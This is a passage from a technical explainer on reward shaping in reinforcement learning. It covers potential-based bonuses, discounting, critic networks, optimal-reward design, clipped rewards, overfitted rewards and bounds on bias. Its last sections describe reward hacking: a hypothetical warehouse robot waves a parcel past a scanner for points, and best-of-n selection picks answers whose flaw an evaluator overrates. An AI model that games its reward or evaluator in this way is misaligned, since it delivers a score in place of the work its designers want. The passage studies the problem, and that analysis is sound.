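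Müller and Kudenko saw the same pattern in a 25-by-25 grid with a perfect potential. Agents that started at −1 or 1 did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 improved quickly but took much longer to become stable, because an untried action looked exactly as good as the best one. Starting very slightly pessimistic about the best actions fixed this.

### Adding a constant to the potential

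If the starting estimates are hard to change, for example because they come from an untrained neural network, the designer can add a constant to the potential instead. This changes the reward for every step but not which states the potential favours. In the corridor, the designer could add 1 to the potential of every cell except the goal, which has to stay at 0.

| Step in the corridor | Reward with Φ = k/10 − 1 | Reward with Φ = k/10 |
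|---|---|---|
| Bump into the wall in cell 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Right from cell 0 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Left from cell 5 | −0.094 | −0.104 |
| Into the goal, including the task reward of 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The agent no longer gets a small reward for bumping into the wall, but the step into the goal now gives a reward of only 0.1. An agent whose estimates start at zero therefore gets better guidance on the way to the goal but a weaker signal when it reaches it.

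Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential raises the reward for every non-final step by b. Müller and Kudenko choose b to cancel the mismatch between the starting estimates and the usual reward per step. They tested this on a grid with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the value of b from their formula.

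The same correction was much less reliable when each step gave a reward of -1. With starting estimates of 0, it subtracts 20 from the potential everywhere except at the end of the episode, so the last step earns an extra reward of about 20 wherever it happens. The program stopped episodes after 250 steps and treated the cut-off as a true ending, so some agents learned to return to a place where time had run out before. Others found the goal and learned very quickly.

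Müller and Kudenko also tried the method with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, each step gives a reward of −1. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task from the previous section, each step gives a reward of 1. Every tested value of b at or below zero beat training without shaping, while with positive values the agent had almost no success. The sign of b mattered in both tasks, but its exact value mattered much less in Cart Pole than the theory for table-based learning suggests.

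### Scale, small steps and the critic

Multiplying the potential by too large a constant can slow learning. With Φ = k/10, the agent loses 0.9 of potential when it steps into the goal. If the designer makes the potential a thousand times larger, the agent loses 900 and gains only the goal reward of 1, so its estimate for entering the goal drops sharply the first time it succeeds. The best policy is unchanged, but the agent has to learn accurate values for the rest of the corridor before it can discover that entering the goal is still worthwhile. For an agent that starts with estimates of zero and earns nothing until the goal, Müller and Kudenko's bounds require every potential to be between 0 and the goal reward.

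Discounting can also make the bonus negative when the agent moves forward. This happens when the agent raises a positive potential by less than (1 − γ)/γ times the potential's current value. In a corridor of 200 steps with γ = 0.99 and Φ = k/200, where k is the number of steps from the left end, each step right raises the potential by 0.005. From about halfway along, the agent loses more to discounting than it gains from the step. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the sign of the bonus depends only on the size of the step. If the steps are constant, the bonus then keeps the same sign all the way.

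Many deep learning agents don't choose actions by comparing Q-values. PPO, one of the most widely used algorithms, trains a policy together with a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state. An action becomes more likely if the return is higher than the critic predicted. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that if the critic has learned to predict V − Φ, where V is the return without shaping, its prediction errors are exactly the same as without shaping.

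Shaping can therefore help this kind of agent only until its critic learns to subtract the potential. A new critic's estimates don't account for the potential, so the bonuses affect what the agent learns. But if the potential depends on something the critic can't observe, such as the agent's position on a map, the critic may never learn to subtract it properly. The bonuses then give the agent information it would otherwise lack, but they also add errors that more training may not remove.

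Many training programs normalise rewards by dividing them by a running estimate of how much the returns vary. Large bonuses increase this estimate, so the program scales the task reward down along with them. The estimate also changes during training, which makes the identity for the critic only approximate.

### How much can a good guess save?

With a perfect potential, the corridor agent would choose correctly in every cell even with a discount factor of 0, because a step right earns 0 and a step left earns less. But an ordinary agent has no information about whether the potential is perfect, so it keeps its discount factor of 0.99 and still estimates rewards many steps ahead.

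Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the agent's horizon explicitly. They choose a number λ between 0 and 1, lower the discount factor from γ to λγ, and replace the missing future with a guess h at the value of the next state:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

With λ = 1 this is the original task. With λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that. They prove that any policy's loss in the original task is the sum of the regret, which measures how badly the agent has solved the shortened task, and the bias, which comes from solving the shortened task instead of the original.

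For a discounted task that never ends, with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the bias. If h is within ε of the true value in every state, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the agent's effective planning range, 1/(1 − λγ), falls from 100 steps to about 9. But the bound is then about 119ε, so an error of 0.01 in the guess could reduce the agent's return by up to 1.19, more than the corridor's total reward. This is a worst case, and a guess that ranks the states correctly can do much better. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues got the best policy by using the value function of an agent that acts at random. When they used the value function of a short-sighted agent, the learner failed at the same λ, even though that agent earned more reward from the start than the random one.

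Their experiments also suggest that potential-based shaping alone may not be enough. They trained simulated robots with SAC, another algorithm with a critic, and raised λ towards 1 during training so that the bias would disappear. The method sped up learning in most of the five tasks they report, though the gain was small in one and the agent may have settled for a worse policy in another. SAC did worse with the potential-based reward alone than with the original reward. In one task the potential was based on 100 times the distance to the target, while the task reward was only −1 or 0, so the difference in scale may well explain part of the failure there. They also tuned SAC's learning rates and discount factor without shaping, which might have put the shaped version at a disadvantage.

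A good guess can also save the agent from exploring unnecessary states. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for an agent that keeps a table, plays episodes of fixed length and knows the reward function. The designer provides a guess Ṽ of each state's value, and the true value is never more than β times the guess. If an action would be worse than the best one even at this upper limit, the agent soon stops trying it and stops visiting any states it could reach only that way. The main term in the paper's bound on the agent's total loss then depends on the number of remaining states.

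The algorithm uses the guess to cap its value estimates and scale its exploration bonuses, so this isn't ordinary reward shaping, but the simulations still give a good idea of when guidance helps. In a maze where the agent started in the middle and the goal was to the left, guidance let it ignore the whole right half, and the gain was large. In a single corridor with the start at one end, there was nothing to rule out, and the gain was much smaller. A loose guess did little harm on an open grid but slowed the agent a lot in the corridors, where it had few routes to choose from. Gupta and colleagues made all their guesses by randomly rescaling the true values, so they didn't test what happens when a designer misunderstands the task.

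Agents can learn some tasks without shaping. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built complete tables for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always picking the action that would be best if it acted at random afterwards. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

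The effective horizon generalises this property. It is roughly the number of steps the agent has to search exhaustively before random play is enough to tell good actions from bad. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the number of steps their simple planning algorithm needs grows exponentially with this horizon rather than with the full length of an episode. They report that the effective horizon also predicts the effects of reward shaping. That can't apply to a potential that is zero whenever an episode ends, because it changes the total reward of every random playout from a given state by the same amount. Shaping can make these comparisons easier only if it isn't potential-based or if the potential can be nonzero when time runs out.

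### A test in mazes with lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar directly tested how the choice of potential affects learning. They trained 160 PPO agents, ten for each combination of task, view and reward, and preregistered the conditions, measures and statistical tests. Both tasks use a 9-by-9 grid from MiniGrid, a set of simple navigation environments. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates the agent from the goal. In LavaCrossing, lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area, while the training program uses the full map to calculate the bonus.

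One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest safe path. Both were scaled to equal −1 at the start. Some agents got no shaping, and others got a one-sided bonus for reducing the straight-line distance, much like the one in the bicycle experiment.

The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is close to the average success rate over training. An agent that learns early and keeps succeeding scores near 1, and one that never learns scores 0.

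| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7-by-7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5-by-5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |
| LavaCrossing, 7-by-7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5-by-5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |

The shortest-path potential helped a lot in LavaCrossing. Without shaping, the agents soon learned to avoid the lava but often couldn't find the opening, and in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time they never got across. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, while the straight-line potential often leads into the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

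In SimpleCrossing, the unshaped agents already did well, so shaping could not help much. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential lowered the score by 0.12 (p = 0.002). This result is the study's best evidence that a correctly implemented potential-based bonus can slow learning down.

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task, and almost all moved in loops. Moving back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including turns. Repeating this forever could earn a discounted total of about 2, while the task reward for reaching the goal is less than 1. The straight-line potential uses the same distances, so the failure comes from the lack of a penalty for moving away.

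Shaping also made agents die more often early in training. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they have to be zero, so stepping into lava earns a bonus. With the straight-line potential, this bonus is about 0.5 halfway to the goal, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping gives the agent no extra reward for dying, but a new agent hasn't learned that yet. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Agents with the one-sided bonus died in only 7.7% of episodes, presumably because they were circling instead. For a simulated agent these deaths only waste time, but a designer who trains a real robot might care about them more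 than about the final policy.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's SimpleCrossing experiments with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while the other seven scored at least 0.94. A negative potential gives a small bonus on every step, even for turning on the spot, and in the failed runs an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Adding 1 to the potential turned this bonus into a small penalty, but two of ten agents still failed, and on average the group did worse than agents without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar couldn't explain the failures. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the potential from such a small view, or that reward normalisation may be the cause, but they tested neither explanation. They found no evidence that shaping helps more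 when the agent sees less.

The exact numbers call for caution because the study is a preprint that tested one algorithm, at its default settings, on two small tasks with ten runs per condition. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose the experiment with the shifted potential after seeing the loops, and their figures for early deaths are also exploratory. The shortest-path potential also requires the designer to have a map and be able to calculate the best route. However, Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2026 experiment with fast-flying drones that had a similar result. At 9 metres per second, no flights succeeded with a reward based on straight-line distance, while 43.75% did with one based on the shortest route, though the shortest-route reward was not exactly potential-based.

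### Running robots and Atari games

Faster learning may not be the main benefit of shaping when the agent already gets frequent reward. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed and turn on command. The basic reward already scored both at every moment. They then added terms for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs, either as ordinary bonuses or in potential-based form.

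The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher basic reward, but its ten runs were more alike, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for ordinary bonuses and 2.025 for no shaping. It was also much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based agents changed far less, while the agents with ordinary bonuses gave up running performance to collect large bonuses. Even at normal weights, the robot with ordinary bonuses ran at a height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly what the designers had picked, while the potential-based one settled at 0.639.

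The guarantee did not strictly apply to these potential-based rewards, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term. They found that training was faster and more stable without it, and they cite earlier work which found that the discount can change the sign of the bonus, as it does in the 200-step corridor.

A designer who has no good guess for the potential can use the agent's current value estimate. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) do this in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* and report faster training on a set of Atari games. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that the method helped in some environments but made learning worse in others. The method also can't do much for an agent that has never found a reward. If a corridor agent's estimates are all zero, its potential is zero everywhere, and it still has to reach the goal by chance before it gets its first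 bonus.

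## Can an agent do better when its reward differs from the designer's goal?

It can, if the agent is too limited to do well by pursuing the designer's goal directly. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which helps only if the agent can find that policy or get close to it. Otherwise, the agent may do better with a reward that has a different best policy.

The ten-step corridor shows this if the agent plans instead of learning. Suppose the agent knows the corridor, looks a fixed number of moves ahead before each move, and picks at random between equally good options. With the task reward alone, an agent that looks two moves ahead wanders randomly until it reaches cell 8. With a bonus of 0.1 for each step right and no penalty for a step left, it walks straight to the goal and gets a task return of 0.914, the highest possible.

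With the same bonus, an agent that looks three moves ahead never reaches the goal. From cell 9, entering the goal at once is worth 1.1, while stepping back, stepping forward again and then entering is worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 1.1 ≈ 1.18, so the agent steps back. It makes the same choice every time it returns to cell 9. An agent that looks ten moves ahead needs no bonus to reach the goal, and this bonus would keep it from getting there too.

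### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward is best for a given agent. They were thinking of evolution, where the goal is fitness and the reward is whatever evolution has built into the animal to make it eat, drink or explore. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restated the question for a designer with a single environment:

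R* = arg max E[U(h)], over all R in 𝓡, where h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩

Here 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer considers. G(R) is the agent when it pursues the reward R, and h is the history produced when this agent acts in the environment M. U(h) is the return of that history under the task reward. The designer tries each R on the agent, scores the resulting behaviour by the task reward, and keeps the R that scores best. If 𝓡 includes the task reward, the chosen reward can't score worse than the task reward would.

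An agent with no limits follows the best policy for whatever reward it gets, so with the task reward it earns the highest task return that any policy can earn. Another reward can match that return, as a potential-based one does, but can't exceed it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, but it follows almost directly from what "no limits" means. A limited agent may earn less than the highest return with the task reward, and then a different reward may close part of the gap, though some agents are so limited that no reward helps them.

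The best reward need not be potential-based. For an agent that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, the potentials along the way cancel, so a potential-based bonus only changes how the agent rates the last position it looks at. A hand-written evaluation applied at the end of a chess program's search has the same effect. A more general reward can also depend on the route to that position. Sorg found that such rewards did better than evaluations of the last position in several planning agents, including one that played Othello.

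### A bird that looks a few steps ahead

Sorg and colleagues tested how the advantage changes with planning depth. A simulated bird lives on a 3-by-3 grid, where walls divide the rows into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The task reward is 1 per worm eaten. The bird can see the worm, learns from experience what its moves do, and plans d steps ahead. It sometimes needs to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that ends with eating the worm.

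The modified reward was a weighted sum of the task reward and a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. With the bonus, the bird explores systematically instead of moving at random when no worm is within its planning depth. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights by simulating the bird for 10,000 steps. They then compared the best modified reward with the task reward over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

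At depth 0 the modified reward didn't help, because a bird that doesn't plan acts at random whatever its reward. It didn't help at depths 8 and 9 either, because the task reward already led to the best behaviour. At the depths in between it helped greatly, and in some cases a bird with the modified reward did as well as one that used the task reward and planned two steps deeper.

Planning further ahead can't remove every limit on an agent. In three more experiments, the bird planned as far ahead as it needed to, but its model of the world was wrong.

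| Worms per 10,000 steps | Random moves | Task reward | Best modified reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 60 | 0.1 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Wind | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

In the first, the bird saw the worm only when standing on it and couldn't remember where it had already looked. With the task reward, it did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The bonus for neglected actions partly replaced the missing memory, though the bird still ate about a third fewer worms than a reference agent that kept track of where the worm might be.

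In the second case, the bird couldn't tell two places in a dark room apart. With the task reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best modified reward penalised it for visiting places where its predictions were often wrong, so it took the longer route around the room. In the third case, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model couldn't represent the link between the worm's position and the wind. The same penalty also helped here. The reference for comparison is the best agent that avoids the room in the second case and the optimal agent in the third.

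### An agent that runs out of time

Q-learning can in principle find the best policy in a small grid, but an agent with a limited lifetime may not have time to. Singh and colleagues put a Q-learner on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's score was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a fixed amount to each combination of hunger and thirst. Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty, although drinking did not itself add to the score. The best penalty was only 0.04, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but made drinking so attractive that it didn't eat often enough.

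Sorg showed that giving an agent more time can reverse which reward is best. In his grid, eating a worm was worth 0.04 and eating a fish was worth 1, but to get a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, the opposite of the designer's ranking, because the agent had too little time left after learning to fish to benefit from it. At 26,000 steps, the best reward penalised worms and favoured fish. In longer lifetimes, an agent with the reward tuned for 25,000 steps kept eating worms, and an agent with the reward tuned for 26,000 overtook it. The task reward was a safer choice but not a very good one. Even with the best constant added to it, the agent didn't switch to fishing until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

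### A discount factor below the designer's own

Many designers distort the agent's objective without thinking of it as a change of reward, by training or planning with a lower discount factor than the one they care about. They usually do this to save computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that it can also improve the agent's decisions when data is scarce, even when those decisions are judged by the higher discount factor.

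Jiang and colleagues study an agent that estimates from data how its actions change the state, then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were right. With a discount factor of 0, it takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions can't mislead it. With a higher discount factor, more policies could turn out best, depending on the estimates. They prove that the set of policies that could turn out best never shrinks as the discount factor rises. In a task with ten states and two actions, it can grow from one policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones. The more policies there are in the set, the more likely one of them looks good only because of errors in the data.

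Let γ₀ be the designer's discount factor and γ ≤ γ₀ the agent's. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the agent knows them, and it has n samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] × R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √[log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is like bias in statistics: it comes from solving a more short-sighted problem, and more data doesn't reduce it. The second is like variance, and it shrinks as n grows. If the designer cares about γ₀ = 0.99 and lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² drops from 10,000 to 100. But the first term rises from 0 to 90 × R_max, when no policy can earn more than 100 × R_max. The bound is therefore much too loose for choosing γ, though it does explain why the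 best value depends on the amount of data.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states each and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The designer's discount factor was 0.99, but the best discount factor for the agent averaged less than about 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. They saw the same pattern in UCT, a planning method that samples possible futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate planning depth always scored best, and that depth grew with the number of samples. Designers can also choose the agent's discount factor by testing on held-out data, and in the experiments this method came close to the best fixed value at every data size.

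If an agent's model is accurate, the only benefit of a shorter planning horizon is less computation. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for properties of a task that limit how much performance the agent loses by using a shorter horizon.

An agent with a low discount factor gives almost no weight to distant rewards. Suppose the corridor has an exit to the left of cell 0 that gives a reward of 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 0.914 from cell 0, so the agent heads for the goal. With γ = 0.7, the goal is worth only 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.040, so the agent takes the exit. More training won't change this, because the exit is the better choice under the agent's objective.

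### Clipped rewards

Clipping is another way designers distort rewards to help an agent learn. DeepMind trained DQN on dozens of Atari games with very different scoring scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single event in another game can be worth hundreds. DeepMind clipped every gain in score to 1 and every loss to −1. This kept the errors the network learned from similar in size across games, so DeepMind could use the same learning rate for all of them.

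The drawback is that clipping removes the difference between small and large gains. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost is worth 200, but after clipping both are worth 1. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can have a pellet now or a ghost nine steps later. With the original rewards, it would compare 10 with about 183 and go for the ghost. With clipped rewards, it compares 1 with 0.914 and eats the pellet. It learns to maximise roughly the number of times it scores, which is harmless in Pong, where every point counts the same, but can hurt its score in games where a few events bring most of the points.

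In terms of the optimal reward problem, clipping compensates for a learner's inability to handle rewards of very different sizes. A learner that rescales its own targets needs clipping less. Rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the rewards, so without clipping the learner can still value eating a ghost more than eating a pellet.

### Rewards that suit only one agent

Designers usually try a reward, watch the agent, and adjust the reward, rather than searching systematically for the best one. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative on the learning set-ups the designer tried but loses to it over a wider range of set-ups.

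They reused the hungry and thirsty agent, now in episodes of 200 steps, and trained Q-learners on 5,196 different rewards, ten times each. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over all of training, agents with this reward spent about 94,000 steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 12,600 when it was 0.99.

Booth and colleagues also ranked all the rewards by the agents' scores and compared the rankings between set-ups, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was never above 0.12 between different discount factors, and it was 0.11 between two learning rates. It ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 between pairs of four algorithms, which were tested on 107 expert-written rewards. These low correlations may partly reflect noise, since each reward had only ten runs and the order of two nearly useless rewards means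 little. A follow-up with 1,000 runs per reward is stronger evidence. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best reward for one set-up did significantly better there than one of the top three from another set-up.

They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, yet 97% of the participants shaped it. After leaving out those who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in easy layouts, they counted 15 of 22 participants (68%) as having overfitted. This figure probably overstates how common the problem is. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had rejected beat their final choice with any one of three standard algorithms, by a margin that works out at 4 steps per 200-step episode. The test also didn't use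 the participants' own settings, so it can't show whether the final reward was better with those settings. Some differences were very large, though. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with a variant of DQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had judged how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up, the same mistake that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles.

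A mistake like this can go unnoticed while the agent is weak. Trial and error only tests the behaviour that the current agent finds, so testing the bonus on the corridor agent that looks two moves ahead doesn't reveal that it will trap an agent that looks three moves ahead. Even a carefully optimised reward has this problem. The best weights for the bird with the hidden worm were 0.147 for a meal and 0.989 for the bonus for neglected actions. A bird that could see the worm and plan a route to it might well eat less with these weights than with the task reward, because it could find better ways to collect the bonus.

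A reward tuned for one task may transfer well to another if the agent keeps the same weakness. When Sorg and colleagues gave the bird in the wind the reward they had tuned for the dark room, it ate 782 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 806 with the reward tuned for the wind. Rounding the reward's weights made little difference.

Transfer to a different learner is harder to judge. *VRAIL* (2025) learned a potential-based reward with one training method, froze it, and gave it to an ordinary DQN agent. All five runs with the added reward succeeded, compared with four of five without it, a difference that could easily be chance. A potential-based reward is also an easy case for transfer, because it can't change which policy is best, even for a stronger agent.

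*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches the designer's preferences. The score doesn't depend on what a particular agent learns, so it could expose the reward for drinking for ever before any training. But adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change the score, so a designer can't use it to predict which of two equally correct rewards a given agent will learn from faster.

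## What happens to a fixed bias as optimisation gets stronger?

The effect depends on whether the objective still includes the true task reward. If the designer adds a small bias to the task reward, the harm is limited to a small amount, however well the agent optimises. If the designer replaces the task reward with a proxy, there is no useful limit on the harm, and an agent that behaves well at one level of optimisation may behave badly at the next.

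### A ceiling on the harm

Suppose an agent trains on the task reward plus w times a bias, where the bias is any fixed reward and w is its weight. For a policy π, let J(π) be the task return and B(π) the total discounted bias, so the objective is J(π) + wB(π). Let π* be the policy with the highest task return and π_w the policy with the highest objective. Then π_w scores at least as well on the objective as π* does:

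J(π_w) + wB(π_w) ≥ J(π*) + wB(π*)

Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π_w) ≤ w[B(π_w) − B(π*)]

The left side is the task return that a perfect optimiser loses because of the bias. The bracket can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest total bias that any policy collects, so

loss ≤ w(B_max − B_min)

If a bonus is between 0 and 0.01 on every step and γ = 0.99, its discounted total lies between 0 and 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1, so it can make the agent lose at most 1 in task reward. The loss in the ten-step corridor can come close to this limit. If the designer gives 0.01 for every step left and nothing for a step right, an agent that walks into the wall in cell 0 for ever collects 1.0, while one that goes straight to the goal gets 0.914. A perfect optimiser therefore chooses the wall and loses the whole 0.914. With γ = 0.999, the same bonus could reduce the task reward by up to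 10 in a task with large enough rewards.

For correctly implemented potential-based shaping, the gap is zero and so is the loss.

A common bias that isn't potential-based is the entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing actions unpredictably to keep it exploring. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the bonus creates a new best policy, which may not be best for the original reward. On each step, the bonus is at most the logarithm of the number of actions, so with two actions, a weight of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most about 0.69. *Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (2020) also gives a performance guarantee for such biases at a fixed weight.

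A perfect optimiser's loss can't fall as the weight rises. Take two weights, w₁ < w₂, and call the best policies for them π₁ and π₂. Each is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

J(π₁) + w₁B(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) + w₁B(π₂)

J(π₂) + w₂B(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) + w₂B(π₁)

Adding these two inequalities and cancelling gives (w₂ − w₁)[B(π₂) − B(π₁)] ≥ 0, so π₂ collects at least as much bias as π₁. Substituting this into the first inequality gives J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂).

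The loss may rise in jumps, though. With the one-sided bonus for stepping right, the perfect corridor agent loses nothing until the bonus reaches about 0.0205, and above that it loses everything. The ceiling is also quite loose below the jump. At a bonus of 0.01, the ceiling is 0.54, while the actual loss is 0.

An imperfect learner can lose more than this. If its policy falls short of the best possible objective by ε, the same algebra gives

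loss ≤ w(B_max − B_min) + ε

Suppose a learner with the 0.01 bonus has never found the goal and has settled on shuttling between cells 8 and 9. It loses 0.914, well above 0.54, because its objective is 0.47 lower than it could be. But an imperfect learner can also gain from a bias. For the planner that looks two moves ahead, for instance, the larger bonus of 0.1 raised the task return. Stronger optimisation shrinks ε and leaves the rest of the ceiling unchanged. This helps if the bias is small, but hurts if only weak optimisation was keeping the agent away from the bonus.

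### When the true return turns down

The ceiling limits where a perfect optimiser ends up, but the agent may pass through a better policy on the way there. In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues studied when this happens. Each of their proxies was (1 − t) times the true reward plus t times another random reward. Dividing by 1 − t doesn't change how a proxy ranks policies, so each one with t below 1 amounts to the true reward plus a bias with weight t/(1 − t). That weight is about 0.11 for t = 0.1 and 9 for t = 0.9. The 19.3% figure for how often the true return began to fall therefore covers everything from mild to overwhelming biases.

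Their explanation is geometric. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The return under any reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so each reward corresponds to the direction in which its return rises fastest.

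An optimiser that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also raises the true return at first, as long as the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually it hits a face of the solid and has to turn to follow it. The new direction may point away from the true reward, and each later turn carries the same risk. Turning away from the true reward is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller, and short-sighted agents were also less affected.

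The same picture gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ. The agent should stop once the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum rate, which is half the maximum for θ = 30 degrees. In the experiments, the rule prevented every downturn but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even though the actual reward would often have kept rising. The rule no longer guarantees that downturns are avoided if the designer underestimates θ.

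### When the objective is a proxy

Often the designer can't measure the task reward and has to train on a proxy. The proxy always equals the task reward plus an error with a weight of 1, so the algebra still holds. But the ceiling is then the range of the error over every policy the agent could follow. The designer can't calculate that range without knowing the task reward, and can't lower the ceiling by reducing the weight, because the weight is fixed at 1.

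A warehouse robot is meant to sort parcels and gets a point for each barcode it scans. Sorting earns 10 points an hour and is worth 10 to the designer. Waving one parcel past the scanner repeatedly is worth nothing to the designer, but it earns a clumsy robot 12 points an hour, so the robot waves. The designer then subtracts 5 points for any hour in which the robot scans the same parcel repeatedly. Waving now earns 7, so the robot goes back to sorting and the correction seems to work. But a more dexterous robot can wave fast enough to score 30 points an hour. It still gets 25 after the penalty, so it waves instead of sorting.

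The designer set the penalty by watching the clumsy robot, whose lack of skill limited what it could gain from the loophole. If the robot had earned the true value of its sorting plus a bonus of between 0 and 2 points an hour, the designer would have lost at most 2 points of sorting value an hour, however dexterous the robot became. Penalising every repeated scan would have closed this loophole, but a robot blocked from one trick may find the next best one.

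Selection alone can also turn a rare error into a common one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the optimiser doesn't need to represent the evaluator's weakness, because keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw that the evaluator scores above everything else. A program that generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose a flawed answer about 63% of the time. With 500 answers, this rises to about 99%. But the paper cautions that an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to this, since a score can leave out a great deal and still rank the available options correctly.

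### Larger networks on misspecified rewards

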